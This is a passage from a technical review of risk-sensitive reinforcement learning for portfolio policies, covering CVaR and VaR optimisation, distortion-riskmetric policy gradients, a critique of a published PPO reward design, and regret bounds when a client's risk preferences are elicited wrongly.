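Here $V(s)$ is the lowest expected loss achievable from state $s$ onwards, and $s'$ is the next state. Q-learning solves this equation by trial and error. The recursion works because the average of a total is the sum of the averages. Losses that have already happened add the same amount to every option, so the best way to continue from a state doesn't depend on how the person got there.

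CVaR lacks this property. Suppose a person first loses 20 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, then chooses between option A (a certain loss of 2) and option B (a 10% chance of losing 15). They minimise CVaR at 90%. A recursion that stored the best CVaR for each state would pick A at the second step, because A has a CVaR of 2 and B has a CVaR of 15. But the worst tenth of totals is exactly the cases in which the person first lost 20. The CVaR of the total is therefore 20 plus the average second loss in those cases, or 22 with A and 21.5 with B. B is the better choice after a first loss of 20, whereas A would be better if the first step were certain to cause no loss.

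Under a static risk objective, the right action depends on what the person has already lost and on what else could have happened. A backward recursion over ordinary states includes neither. Nested risk avoids this problem by changing the objective, but a pipeline that has elicited a static objective needs another method.

### Adding the accumulated loss to the state

One remedy starts from the formula that defines CVaR as a minimum over a threshold $r$. With $r$ fixed, the only part that depends on the policy is $E[\max(L-r,0)]$, the expected amount by which the total loss exceeds the threshold. This is an ordinary expected loss, incurred all at once at the end, so the recursion works again if the state includes the loss so far. The program solves this problem for many values of $r$ and keeps the best result. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026)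 traces the method to Bäuerle and Ott (2011).

In the example, the best threshold is 20. After a first loss of 20, every further loss counts in full, so the program minimises the average further loss and picks B. After a first loss of zero, neither option can take the total above 20, so the choice makes no difference. The score is $20 + 10 \times 0.1 \times 1.5 = 21.5$, as before.

The same idea covers every concave distortion function with $h(1)=1$, because such a function is a weighted mixture of CVaRs, each with its own threshold. VaR needs a different argument. A policy's VaR at 90% is at most $z$ exactly when the probability of losing no more than $z$ is at least 90%. That probability is the expected value of a variable that is 1 if the loss is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise, so the program can maximise it by recursion and then look for the smallest $z$ at which the maximum is at least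 90%. The inter-quantile range is harder, because it puts conditions on two quantiles at once.

Variance can also be split into per-step terms once the state includes the accumulated loss $y$. A new loss $c$ raises the squared total by $2yc + c^2$, which the program can count at the step where the loss occurs. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses a discounted version of this identity.

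Some objectives need an even larger state. Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, study goals that depend on how often a policy visits each state, such as exploring a building evenly. In their example, a robot has three rooms to explore and may be irreparably damaged on the way to the third. A risk-seeking robot tries to reach all three, while a risk-averse one alternates between the two safe rooms. The best action depends on how much time the robot has spent in each room, so they add a record of visits to the state. They then plan from the current situation using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations, and prove that this can get as close to the best policy as desired. However, the record of visits grows with the number of states and actions, and the robot has to plan while it acts.

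### Learning the whole distribution

A program can also learn every quantile of the future loss instead of one number per state, usually by quantile regression. To estimate the 90% quantile, the program minimises an average penalty of 0.9 for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the estimate and 0.1 for each unit by which it falls short. Because an underestimate carries nine times the penalty of an equally large overestimate, the estimate settles where a tenth of outcomes lie above it.

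Knowing the distribution doesn't by itself make the choice of actions correct. A program that picked the action with the lowest CVaR in each state would still choose A in the example. Luo and Delage build on a recursion for VaR by Hau and colleagues (2025) that does give the right choice. In terms of losses, it is

$$q(s,\alpha,a) = \mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha}\Big[\,c(s,a) + \gamma \min_{a'} q(s',u,a')\Big],$$

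where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Drawing a random level and looking up its quantile is a way of sampling from the distribution of later losses, and the program chooses the best action separately for each level. When it acts, it begins with a target for the total loss, subtracts what it loses at each step, and looks up which level the remainder corresponds to in the new state. The accumulated loss therefore still matters, although it enters through the level.

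### Exponential utility

For one family of static objectives, the ordinary state is enough. The entropic risk measure is

$$\rho_\beta(L) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log E\big[e^{\beta L}\big],$$

with a higher $\beta$ for a more cautious person. Option B scores about 3 at $\beta = 0.1$, and A becomes the better choice once $\beta$ exceeds roughly 0.042. The exponential of a sum is a product, so a past loss multiplies the expectation for every option by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged.

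Discounting makes the static objective less sensitive to risk at later steps. A loss at step $t$ counts $\gamma^t$ times as much, so the objective treats it with a risk parameter of $\beta\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the parameter falls to a tenth of its starting value after 22 steps, and the person is almost risk neutral about anything later. In *Beyond Expectation*, Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026) instead keep $\beta$ fixed at every step, which gives a nested objective. They prove that their recursion has exactly one solution and that the gap between the nested and static scores shrinks in proportion to $\beta$ as $\beta$ approaches zero.

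Jonnalagadda and colleagues' method for learning from samples is less convincing. It replaces the logarithm with an approximation based on a learned model of the next state. By their own analysis, once that model is accurate, the method estimates an ordinary expected value plus a term for how unpredictable the next state is. That term doesn't depend on how bad the possible next states are. For a risk-averse agent, its sign makes unpredictable transitions look better, which is the opposite of caution. They report results competitive with established methods, but this bias makes it hard to say which attitude to risk the trained policy has.

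For normally distributed losses, $\rho_\beta$ equals the mean plus $\beta/2$ times the variance, so exponential utility, like the mean-variance objective, determines how much to invest. But it differs from the objectives that Liu and colleagues elicit, and being easier to optimise doesn't justify substituting it for a client's distortion function.

### The policy gradient for a distortion riskmetric

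Policy gradient methods run the current policy many times, compute how a small change in its parameters would change the objective, and adjust the parameters, without recursion over risk scores. *Policy Gradient Methods for Distortion Risk Measures* (Vijayan and Prashanth, 2021) derives the gradient for objectives defined by a distortion function. The paper states it for rewards to be maximised. The concave functions it lists would favour gambles in that setting, but they favour caution when applied to losses to be minimised.

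Let $X$ be the total loss of a trajectory and $S(x)$ the probability that the loss exceeds $x$ under the current policy. An equivalent way to write the riskmetric is

$$\rho_h(X) = \int_{-\infty}^{0}\big(h(S(x)) - h(1)\big)\,\mathrm{d}x + \int_0^{\infty} h(S(x))\,\mathrm{d}x.$$

Only $S$ depends on the policy's parameters. Differentiating with respect to them gives

$$\nabla\rho_h = \int h'(S(x))\,\nabla S(x)\,\mathrm{d}x.$$

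The next step is to express $\nabla S(x)$ in terms of trajectories that the program can observe. The probability of a trajectory is a product of two kinds of factor: the probabilities with which the environment responds, which the policy can't change, and the probabilities with which the policy chose its actions. Let $G = \sum_t \nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$, the direction in which to move the parameters to make the trajectory's actions more likely. Then $\nabla S(x) = E[\mathbf{1}\{X > x\}\,G]$, where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the loss exceeds $x$ and 0 otherwise. Substituting this and exchanging the integral and the expectation gives

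$$\nabla\rho_h = E\big[\,G\,\psi(X)\,\big],\qquad \psi(X) = \int_m^X h'(S(x))\,\mathrm{d}x,$$

where $m$ is the lowest possible loss. The quantity $\psi(X)$ is the training signal for the trajectory. Moving against the gradient makes actions with a high signal less likely. Adding a constant to every signal changes nothing on average, because $G$ has a mean of zero.

For the mean, $h'$ is 1 everywhere, so the signal is the loss itself, measured from $m$. For CVaR at level $\alpha$, $h'$ equals $1/(1-\alpha)$ when its argument is below $1-\alpha$ and zero when it is above. The probability of exceeding $x$ is below $1-\alpha$ only when $x$ is above the VaR, so the integral starts to grow there:

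$$\psi(X) = \frac{\max(X - \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha,\,0)}{1-\alpha}.$$

In practice, the program replaces $S$ with the shares observed in a batch of runs. Suppose five runs of a policy lose 0, 1, 2, 4 and 10. The table gives their signals under three objectives. The middle objective uses $h(u) = 2u - u^2$, whose riskmetric is the expected loss of the worse of two independent runs.

| Total loss | Mean | Worse of two runs | CVaR at 70% |
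|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 13.2 | 20 |

The estimated gradient is biased because the program evaluates $h'$ at an estimated probability. Vijayan and Prashanth prove that its mean squared error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of runs in the batch. They also prove that their algorithm approaches a point where the gradient is nearly zero, though this may not be the best policy.

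Their proof requires a smooth $h$, and none of the 19 candidates in Liu and colleagues' elicitation experiments is smooth. For CVaR, $h$ has a kink, which does little harm when losses are continuous. For VaR, $h$ has a jump, so its derivative is zero except for an infinite spike at the jump. The integral is then a step function, and every trajectory that loses more than the VaR gets the same signal, whether it loses slightly more or catastrophically more. That signal is 1 divided by the probability density of losses at the VaR, so the program has to estimate this density as well as a quantile.

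### Why so few trajectories carry information

In the last column of the table, one run in five provides a learning signal. For CVaR at 90%, about one in ten does, and for CVaR at 99%, one in a hundred. Basing each update on 100 tail runs would take about 1,000 runs at 90% and 10,000 at 99%. Luo and Delage train with 20 runs per update, so at 90% only two are in the tail.

Most implementations subtract a constant from the signals, which gives the other 18 runs a signal too. But the signal is the same for all of them, whether a run lost nothing or its loss fell just short of the VaR. CVaR doesn't distinguish these runs either. Even so, ignoring the difference is a handicap early in training, when the policy might otherwise learn from a lucky good run how to avoid the tail altogether.

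The signal can also vanish completely. In Luo and Delage's maze, each step adds 1 to the loss and a run ends after 100 steps, so an agent that wanders without finding the exit has a loss of 100. If more than a tenth of runs end that way and none has a larger loss, the VaR at 90% is also 100. No run exceeds it, so every signal is zero. The standard CVaR gradient failed to learn a reasonable policy in this maze.

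Luo and Delage's remedy uses the fact that CVaR is the average of the VaRs in the tail. They compute one gradient from the usual CVaR signal and another from their recursion for VaR, which uses every run. They then update the policy with a weighted average of the two. The maze has a long, safe route and a shorter one through a square whose cost has a standard deviation of 30. Over ten repetitions, their method learned the safe route quickly and consistently.

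Return capping, an earlier method by Mead and colleagues, also reached good average results but did not always find the safe route. It counts the part of each loss above a fixed threshold, the VaR of the best policy. A fixed threshold still provides a learning signal when most runs are bad, but in most problems nobody knows the best policy's VaR in advance.

In a lunar landing task, Luo and Delage added noise with a standard deviation of 100 to the reward for landing on the right. When the objective was CVaR over the worst fifth of outcomes, only their method ended up landing on the left almost every time. The tasks are small and built so that the cautious behaviour is obvious. Luo and Delage also have not proved that the VaR part converges from an arbitrary start. The idea could extend to any distortion function $h$ that rises from 0 to 1 without falling, by drawing quantile levels according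 to $h$ instead of evenly from the tail.

Tangri and Calliess avoid tail estimates altogether. They want the probability of exceeding a cost limit $\ell$ to be at most $\varepsilon$, and use Cantelli's inequality, which guarantees this for any distribution whose mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ satisfy

$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}-1} \;\le\; \ell.$$

Every run contributes to the mean and the standard deviation, so the estimate stays stable when $\varepsilon$ is small. In three test environments, this method was the only one that reliably stayed within the limit during training.

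This method adds caution that nobody asked for. The multiplier on $\sigma$ is 3 when $\varepsilon$ is 10% and almost 10 when it is 1%. For a normal distribution, 1.3 and 2.3 would be enough. For option B, the left-hand side at 10% is $1.5 + 3 \times 4.5 = 15$, exactly its CVaR at 90%, because two-outcome gambles like B are the worst case for the inequality. For the fund with an average gain of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 4, the left-hand side is 11.6, although the CVaR is about 6.6. The method suits an engineer who needs a guarantee, but in a pipeline it would replace the client's elicited objective with a much more cautious one.

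Another approach estimates the far tail of the losses by fitting a curve from extreme value theory to those above a moderately high threshold. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) describes how Davar and colleagues built this into policy training in 2025. Their version estimates the gradient by changing one parameter at a time, so a policy with $p$ parameters needs about $p$ extra evaluations for each update. This is impractical for the policy network in Liu and colleagues' pipeline, which has roughly 8,700 parameters.

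Scarce tail data also makes it hard to check a finished policy. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, estimate the CVaR of a fixed policy by running more simulations of the parts of the process that affect the tail most. With large samples, the safer of their two versions has an error variance at most twice that of the ideal allocation of simulations. The method requires sampling those parts separately, which is possible in a simulator but not with historical prices.

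### The algorithm with three networks

Liu and colleagues base their second stage on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method. A policy network takes the index price, the time left, the market phase and current wealth, and returns the average trade size and how much to vary it at random. Since starting wealth is fixed, current wealth gives the accumulated loss that the policy needs under a static objective. A value network predicts future rewards. A quantile network takes the starting state and a level such as 90%, and returns the corresponding quantile of the final loss. Each round of training has five steps.

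1. Run the current policy on a batch of price histories.
2. Use the quantile network to compute the riskmetric for each run's starting state, and give the run minus this number as its final reward. For each earlier day on which wealth is below its starting value, subtract the shortfall.
3. Compute the advantage of each action, which is how much better the rewards turned out than the value network predicted.
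4. Make actions with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. PPO removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 20% in one round. Update the value network too.
5. Add the final losses to a store of past results, known as a replay buffer, and train the quantile network on random samples from it.

The second step needs a single procedure that works for any distortion function. Liu and colleagues cut the interval from 0 to 1 into $n$ equal slices with endpoints $t_i$ and midpoints $\bar t_i$, and approximate the riskmetric by

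$$\rho_h \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} q(1-\bar t_i)\,\big[h_c(t_i) - h_c(t_{i-1})\big] + \sum_j \Delta h(\xi_j)\; q(1-\xi_j).$$

Here $q$ is the quantile network's output, $h_c$ is the continuous part of $h$, and $\Delta h(\xi_j)$ is the size of the jump at $\xi_j$. For CVaR at 90% with 20 slices, the sum is the average of the quantiles at 97.5% and 92.5%. For the fund, this gives about 6.4 instead of the true 6.6, and more slices would reduce the error. For VaR, the sum is a single quantile. This part of the algorithm is sound and handles functions that fall as well as rise, such as the one for the inter-quantile range.

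### What the printed reward trains

The derivation above requires a signal that depends on the trajectory's own loss, but the final reward in the published algorithm depends only on the starting state. For example, if the VaR at 90% is 10,000 and two runs from the same state lose 0 and 30,000, the correct CVaR signals are 0 and 200,000. The published algorithm gives both runs the same final reward.

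A reward $R(s_0)$ that depends only on the starting state contributes nothing to the policy gradient on average:

$$E\big[G\,R(s_0)\big] = E\big[R(s_0)\,E[G\mid s_0]\big] = 0.$$

The riskmetric may be accurate, but the policy receives no information about which actions would lower it. Liu and colleagues use the value network's predictions to compute the advantages, so errors in those predictions can accidentally influence the policy's updates, but nothing makes that influence favour a lower riskmetric.

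That leaves the daily penalties, which don't depend on $h$. So the algorithm, as printed, trains every client's policy towards the same goal, whether the client minimises CVaR at 95% or the inter-quantile range. A policy that never trades achieves that goal perfectly. The last day's trade affects no penalty, so the policy receives no training signal for it.

Yet the policies Liu and colleagues plot differ between objectives, often in the expected direction. For example, the policy for CVaR at 95% buys in fewer states than the one for CVaR at 90%. Either their code computes a different reward from the one in the paper, or the differences come from randomness in training. Telling which would require seeing the code. In early November 2026, IDEAS, an index of economics papers, still listed no revision of the July paper.

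The algorithm that they extended does not have this problem. Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Risk Sensitive Contract-unified Reinforcement Learning Approach for Option Hedging*, train a policy to protect a dealer who has sold an option. When the dealer cares only about CVaR, the final reward is

$$R_T = -\Big[\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha + \frac{\max(X-\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha,\,0)}{1-\alpha}\Big],$$

where $X$ is the run's own final loss and the program learns the VaR during training. Apart from a constant and the change of sign from loss to reward, this is exactly the signal in the derivation. In a test on 100,000 simulated price paths for one option, the trained policy had a CVaR at 97.5% of 1.07, compared with 1.20 for the standard hedging rule. The correct signal can therefore work with PPO, at least for CVaR.

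Extending it to other distortion functions would not require a fourth network. The quantile network already describes the whole distribution of losses, so a program can compute $\psi(X)$ from a grid of levels $p_i$ by adding up

$$h'(1-p_i)\,\big[q(p_{i+1}) - q(p_i)\big]$$

over the part of the grid where the quantiles are below $X$. At a jump in $h$, it adds the size of the jump times the slope of the quantile curve there, which supplies the density that VaR requires. Minus this total would be the final reward. The published sum could still be useful for reporting a policy's score.

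### Interim losses and old data

Even if the final reward were corrected, the daily penalties, which nobody elicited, would still make the policy depart from the client's objective. Suppose one strategy loses 1 on the first day and recovers it on the tenth, while another stays level for nine days and loses 1 on the tenth. The first ends with no loss, so every distortion riskmetric with $h(1)=1$ ranks it above the second. But the first incurs nine daily penalties of 1 and the second incurs none, so the algorithm favours the second if the penalties and the riskmetric are in the same units.

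Peng and colleagues use a similar penalty for hedging errors before the option expires, and report that their method still performs well when they set all rewards before expiry to zero. Dropping the penalties therefore seems the better default, though the agent would then learn only from the final reward, which may slow learning.

The replay buffer causes a different error. It contains losses from earlier policies, so the quantile network learns the distribution of a mixture of old and new behaviour. If half the buffer comes from an old policy that chose option B and half from the current one, which chooses A, the mixture's CVaR at 90% is 8.5, while the current policy's is 2. With the reward as printed, this only distorts a number that doesn't affect the policy, but with a corrected reward it would misplace the threshold. A threshold that is too high would leave even fewer trajectories with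 a signal.

The error should fade as training settles and the policies in the buffer become more alike. The extra data also helps estimate extreme quantiles, which a single batch barely covers. Peng and colleagues avoid the error by training their VaR estimate only on the current batch. Vijayan and Prashanth offer a way to keep old runs by weighting each run by how likely the current policy is to take the same actions, relative to the policy that generated it. Over ten trading days, each weight is a product of ten ratios, so the weights can vary widely, and a short buffer may be simpler.

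## How do errors in elicitation change the resulting policy?

A policy trained for a slightly wrong objective may still be exactly the one the client wanted, or one the client would never have accepted. This depends on how much the true and elicited objectives differ over the losses that the available policies can produce.

### A bound on the regret

Write $\rho^*$ for the true objective and $\hat\rho$ for the elicited one, and suppose their scores differ by at most $d$ on every distribution of losses that some policy can produce. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the true objective. The optimiser stops at a policy $\hat\pi$ whose elicited score is within $\eta$ of the lowest possible. Then

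$$\rho^*(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\hat\rho(\hat\pi)+d\;\le\;\hat\rho(\pi^*)+\eta+d\;\le\;\rho^*(\pi^*)+\eta+2d.$$

The outer steps swap one objective for the other, which adds at most $d$ to the regret each time. The middle step holds because $\hat\pi$ is at most $\eta$ worse than any other policy under the elicited objective. The regret under the true objective is therefore at most $2d$ plus the optimiser's error $\eta$.

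This bound is the smallest possible without further assumptions. Suppose two policies have true scores of 0 and 10, but the elicited objective scores both at 5. Then $d$ is 5, and the optimiser may pick either policy. If it picks the worse one, the regret is 10.

Most errors do less damage than that. If the elicited objective adds 1,000 to every score, $d$ is 1,000 but the regret is zero, because the ranking of policies stays the same. Doubling every score is harmless for the same reason. Regret comes from errors that differ between policies, and it can't exceed the difference between the largest and smallest values of $\rho^*-\hat\rho$, plus $\eta$. If the best policy beats every other by more than $2d$, a perfect optimiser still finds it.

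Suppose the true objective is CVaR at 95% and the elicited one is CVaR at 90% in the earlier choice between a certain loss of 10 and a 6% chance of losing 15. The elicited objective scores the gamble at 9 instead of 15 and the certain loss correctly at 10, so $d$ is 6 and the basic bound is 12. The difference between the two errors gives a bound of 6. The optimiser takes the gamble, so the actual regret is 15 − 10 = 5.

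### From distortion functions to regret

Nobody can list every distribution that a policy might produce, so in practice $d$ has to come from the distortion functions themselves. Liu and colleagues prove that

$$|\rho_{h_1}(L)-\rho_{h_2}(L)|\;\le\;(U+2M)\,\sup_{u}|h_1(u)-h_2(u)|,$$

if no loss exceeds $U$ and no gain exceeds $M$. The proof treats the riskmetric as an area. Over the range of possible losses, the height of the area at $x$ is $h$ evaluated at the probability of a loss of at least $x$, so swapping one function for the other changes the height by at most the largest gap between them. Over the range of gains, the formula also subtracts $h(1)$. Both terms can be wrong there, which is why $M$ counts twice. If both functions end at 1, the second error disappears and $U+M$ is enough.

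For losses between 0 and 1,000, the table compares the bound on $d$ with the actual difference in scores when losses are spread evenly over that range.

| Objectives | Largest gap between functions | Bound on $d$ | Actual difference, evenly spread losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 90% and 95% | 0.5 | 500 | 25 |
| VaR at 90% and 95% | 1 | 1,000 | 50 |
| VaR at 95% and CVaR at 95% | 1 | 1,000 | 25 |

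For evenly spread losses, the bound is 20 to 40 times too large. Doubling it to bound the regret gives 1,000 or 2,000. All these scores lie between 0 and 1,000, so the regret cannot exceed 1,000 anyway, and the result is uninformative for all three pairs.

Yet the bound on $d$ is exact in the worst case. A 5% chance of losing 1,000 has a CVaR of 500 at the 90% level and 1,000 at the 95% level. With a 7% chance of the same loss, the VaR is 0 at the 90% level and 1,000 at the 95% level. The bound is loose for ordinary, spread-out losses but tight for losses concentrated in a single large outcome, which an optimiser may well produce.

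A finer list of candidates helps for CVaR but not for VaR. The functions for CVaR at 90% and 91% differ by only 0.1, whereas those for VaR at any two levels differ by 1, even at 90% and 90.1%. In Liu and colleagues' trading problem, the bound on the regret is infinite because nothing limits the size of a position. Even if every ten-day result stayed within 5% of the starting wealth of 300,000, the bound for CVaR at 90% and 95% would be 45,000, which is more than the 30,000 between the best and worst results.

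For two CVaR levels, a ratio is more useful than a difference. If no outcome is a gain, CVaR at 95% is at least as large as CVaR at 90% and at most twice as large, because the worst twentieth of cases makes up half of the worst tenth. It follows that

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{95}(\hat\pi)\le 2\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{90}(\hat\pi)\le 2\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{90}(\pi^*)\le 2\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{95}(\pi^*).$$

A perfectly optimised policy for the 90% level can therefore at most double the client's true risk score, however large the losses are. VaR has no such bound, because the VaR at 90% can be zero while the VaR at 95% is very large.

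### Misjudging risk aversion in a portfolio

With a mean-variance objective, the regret has an exact formula. Suppose a share fund returns $m = 5\%$ a year more than cash on average, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 20%. A client who puts a fraction $w$ of their wealth in the fund scores the result, relative to cash, as

$$\rho_A(w) = -m\,w+\tfrac{A}{2}\,\sigma^2w^2.$$

$A$, which economists call the coefficient of risk aversion, is twice the $\theta$ of earlier sections. The score is lowest at $w^*=m/(A\sigma^2)$, where it equals $-m^2/(2A\sigma^2)$. A client with $A=4$ should put 31% of their wealth in the fund. Access to the fund is then worth as much to them as a guaranteed extra return of 0.78% a year.

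If the elicitation stage returns $\hat A$ instead, the policy invests $m/(\hat A\sigma^2)$. The score is a parabola in $w$, so the regret is $\tfrac{A}{2}\sigma^2$ times the squared error in the position:

$$\text{regret}=\frac{m^2}{2A\sigma^2}\left(\frac{A}{\hat A}-1\right)^2.$$

The fraction in front is the total benefit of having the fund, and the bracketed term is the error in the position divided by the correct position.

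| Elicited risk aversion (true value 4) | Share in the fund | Regret per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 94% | 3.13% |
| 2 | 63% | 0.78% |
| 3 | 42% | 0.09% |
| 4 | 31% | 0 |
| 5 | 25% | 0.03% |
| 8 | 16% | 0.20% |

An estimate at half the true value removes the entire benefit of the fund, while one at double the true value loses only a quarter of it. This is because the position is inversely proportional to $\hat A$. An estimate of 2 puts 31 percentage points too much in the fund, but an estimate of 8 puts only 16 points too little there, and the regret grows with the square of the error in the position. Overestimating can never lose more than the whole benefit, because at worst the client holds only cash. The loss from underestimating has no such limit, and at a third of the true value it is four times the benefit, so the client would have been much better off in a savings account.

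Small errors in estimating $A$ do little harm here because the score is nearly flat around the best position. An estimate that is 10% too low loses the client about 0.01% a year. The general bound doesn't account for this flatness. If the client can invest up to all their wealth, halving $A$ changes the score by up to 4 percentage points, so the bound on the regret is 8%, ten times the actual regret.

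When the policy can scale its whole position, the best choice under a distortion riskmetric is either zero or the position limit. The objective therefore has no flat region around an intermediate optimum, and a small error in the elicited distortion function may either have no effect or move the client from one extreme to the other.

Two errors can also cancel. Suppose a program infers risk aversion from a client's holdings on the wrong assumption that the fund beats cash by 10% a year. The client holds 31% in the fund, so the program infers an $A$ of 8. If the second stage uses the same wrong return, it recommends 31%, which is right. If someone then corrects the return to 5% in the second stage only, the recommendation drops to 16%. The better forecast makes the policy worse because the error in the inferred $A$ had offset the error in the old forecast.

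### Confusing VaR with CVaR

Errors about the tail can be far more expensive. Suppose the client minimises CVaR at 95%, but the elicitation stage returns VaR at 95%. The policy has to choose between a certain loss of 10 and a 4% chance of losing 1,000. The gamble loses nothing 96% of the time, so its VaR is 0 and the optimiser accepts it. Its true score is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{95}=\frac{0.04\times 1{,}000}{0.05}=800,$$

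compared with 10 for the certain loss. The regret is 790. The gamble is also worse on average, with a mean loss of 40. Liu and colleagues' candidate set contains both measures at 90% rather than 95%, and there a 9% chance of the same loss would cause the same problem.

The questions may contain little evidence about this difference. VaR and CVaR at 95% differ only because of losses beyond the 95% quantile, but Liu and colleagues' sample question lists only every tenth percentile, so the client sees nothing between the 90% quantile and the largest possible loss. If those are 0 and 1,000, the table is consistent with a 9% chance of losing 1,000, which makes both measures 1,000. It is also consistent with a 0.1% chance, which makes the VaR 0 and the CVaR 20. The client and the program each have to assume how losses are distributed between the two listed values. If they assume different things,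 the answer reflects the client's assumption as much as their attitude to risk.

The 20-quantile questions in the experiments are better, but they come from stocks, whose losses tend to have similar shapes. If all the losses were normally distributed with the same mean, VaR at 95% would be the mean plus 1.64 standard deviations and CVaR would be the mean plus 2.06. Both would rank every pair of stocks by standard deviation, so we could never tell from the client's answers which measure they use. The losses of real stocks differ enough in shape that the two measures rank some pairs differently, but usually by a small margin, and a logit choice model predicts the most mistakes when the margin is small.

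The policy can create losses with unusual distributions by trading. Suppose it can bet on a fair coin up to five times. A single bet of 1 has a VaR and a CVaR of 1 at the 95% level, so someone who minimises either would decline it. Now suppose the policy doubles its stake after each loss and stops after the first win. It gains 1 unless it loses all five bets, in which case it loses 31. The chance of that is 1 in 32, or about 3%, so the VaR at 95% is −1, which is better than not betting, but the CVaR is 19. No question about a single bet would have warned the client about this strategy, yet a policy that observes its wealth and the time left, as Liu and colleagues' policy does, has all the information it needs to learn it.

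*Preference-fitting Framework* (Dai, Liang and Liu, 2026) gives an example of how precisely an optimal policy can use the part of the distribution that VaR ignores. An investor starts with 0.9 and evaluates final wealth with the prospect-theory function, which favours gambling below the reference point. A VaR constraint requires at least a 99% chance of finishing the year with 0.4 or more. Under the best policy, the investor finishes with nothing in the worst 1% of markets, the most the constraint allows, and with the required minimum of 0.4 in roughly the next 8%.

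Training is more likely than random sampling to produce a policy whose risk the elicited objective understates. A policy can have a low elicited score because it is good for the client or because the objective understates its risk, and the optimiser favours it in either case. The more strategies the optimiser can search, the more likely it is to find one whose risk is badly understated. An objective that matches the client's answers to all 100 questions can therefore still lead to a policy the client would reject at once.

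### What research on learned rewards adds

Researchers have studied the same problem for systems that learn rewards and then maximise their expected value. Several works use a distance between two rewards to bound the regret, which is the loss from using the best policy for one reward when the other is correct. One of them, *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), converts both rewards to a standard form before bounding the regret.

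*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) gives a lower bound on regret for learners limited to a fixed dataset. For every learning method, there is some true reward for which the regret is at least of order $\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ measures how far the true reward is from the closest one in the learner's model and $C$ measures how poorly the data cover the available policies. More data doesn't remove this term. For example, suppose a learned payoff is exact except in one situation in 10,000, where it is wrong by 100. The average squared error is only 1, but a policy that brings about that situation every time has an error of 100, which is $\sqrt{10{,}000\times 1}$.

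The same mechanism applies to risk objectives. VaR and CVaR may differ noticeably on very few of the elicitation questions, but they differ by 800 on the distribution that the trained policy produces. The exact rate may not apply, because the theorem concerns expected rewards.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how wrong a learned reward can be when the assumptions about the person are slightly off. It measures the error with a distance that is zero only when two rewards rank all policies the same way. The ordinary distance between rewards is a poor measure of how harmful an error is, because a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank all policies in opposite orders. It can also be large when the ranking is unchanged, as when a reward is multiplied by a thousand.

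Part of this criticism applies to measuring distance by the largest gap between distortion functions. The functions $h$ and $2h$ can be far apart but always rank options the same way. The more dangerous case, where two functions are close but rank options in opposite orders, can't arise in the same way among functions that never decrease and end at 1, because the negative of such a function isn't in the class.

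Their theorem on the discount factor shows that if the program's value differs from the person's at all, the learned reward can be almost unrelated to the true one. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.95 can pay 950 today to receive 1,000 next year. The deal has a net value of zero to them, so they are indifferent to it. A program that assumes 0.96 values the deal at a gain of 10, so it has to invent a cost of 10 to explain the person's indifference. If the amounts are a thousand times larger, the invented cost is 10,000. The theorem allows payoffs of any size, so the error has no limit.

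This result doesn't carry over to a pipeline that takes monetary losses as given, since the program can't invent costs there. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, although the set must still contain the true reward. But the theorem does matter for systems that learn payoffs from behaviour over time and then add a risk measure, because the risk measure would act on the invented costs.

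They prove a matching theorem for errors about how likely each outcome is. It applies to models of people who care only about the expected payoff of each action, so it doesn't cover someone who minimises a tail measure. Tail measures are sensitive to these errors, some more than others. If the chance of losing 1,000 is really 5.1% and the program estimates it at 4.9%, the program calculates a 95% VaR of 0 instead of 1,000. The same error changes the CVaR only from 1,000 to 980.

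Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as harmful. Skalse and Abate prove that, under any choice model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, two very different rewards can lead to almost identical behaviour. This happens because most of a reward can consist of terms that cancel out over time, so only a tiny part affects decisions. Choosing from a short list of well-separated risk objectives avoids the problem if the true objective is on the list, because a small change in how often the person makes mistakes doesn't change which objective the evidence favours.

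In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate proved that, under the standard models, assuming the wrong level of randomness in people's choices does not change how the inferred rewards rank policies. For example, assuming that people are twice as consistent as they are only halves the inferred rewards.

Similarly, for a given set of answers, the learning rate in Liu and colleagues' update affects the program's confidence but not which candidate it ranks first.

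The property fails when a program estimates a risk parameter from losses with a fixed scale. Suppose a gamble has a mean loss that is 1 lower than a certain loss and a variance that is 10 higher. A client with $\theta=0.2$ scores the gamble as 1 worse than the certain loss and, under a logit model with $\beta=1$, turns it down 73% of the time. A program that assumes $\beta=2$ would infer from that frequency that the gamble is only 0.5 worse, and so that $\theta=0.15$. In the portfolio example, underestimating risk aversion by a quarter would reduce the fund's benefit by a ninth.

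### Simulated investors

Cha, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Portfolio Optimization with Synthetic Investor Data*, tried to measure the welfare loss from misjudged preferences. They simulated investors who chose among ten assets and differed in risk aversion, sensitivity to trading costs and dislike of carbon-intensive companies. In each run, a program inferred all three preferences from 100 portfolios. They gave the program the true expected returns and covariances, a large advantage over any real robo-advisor.

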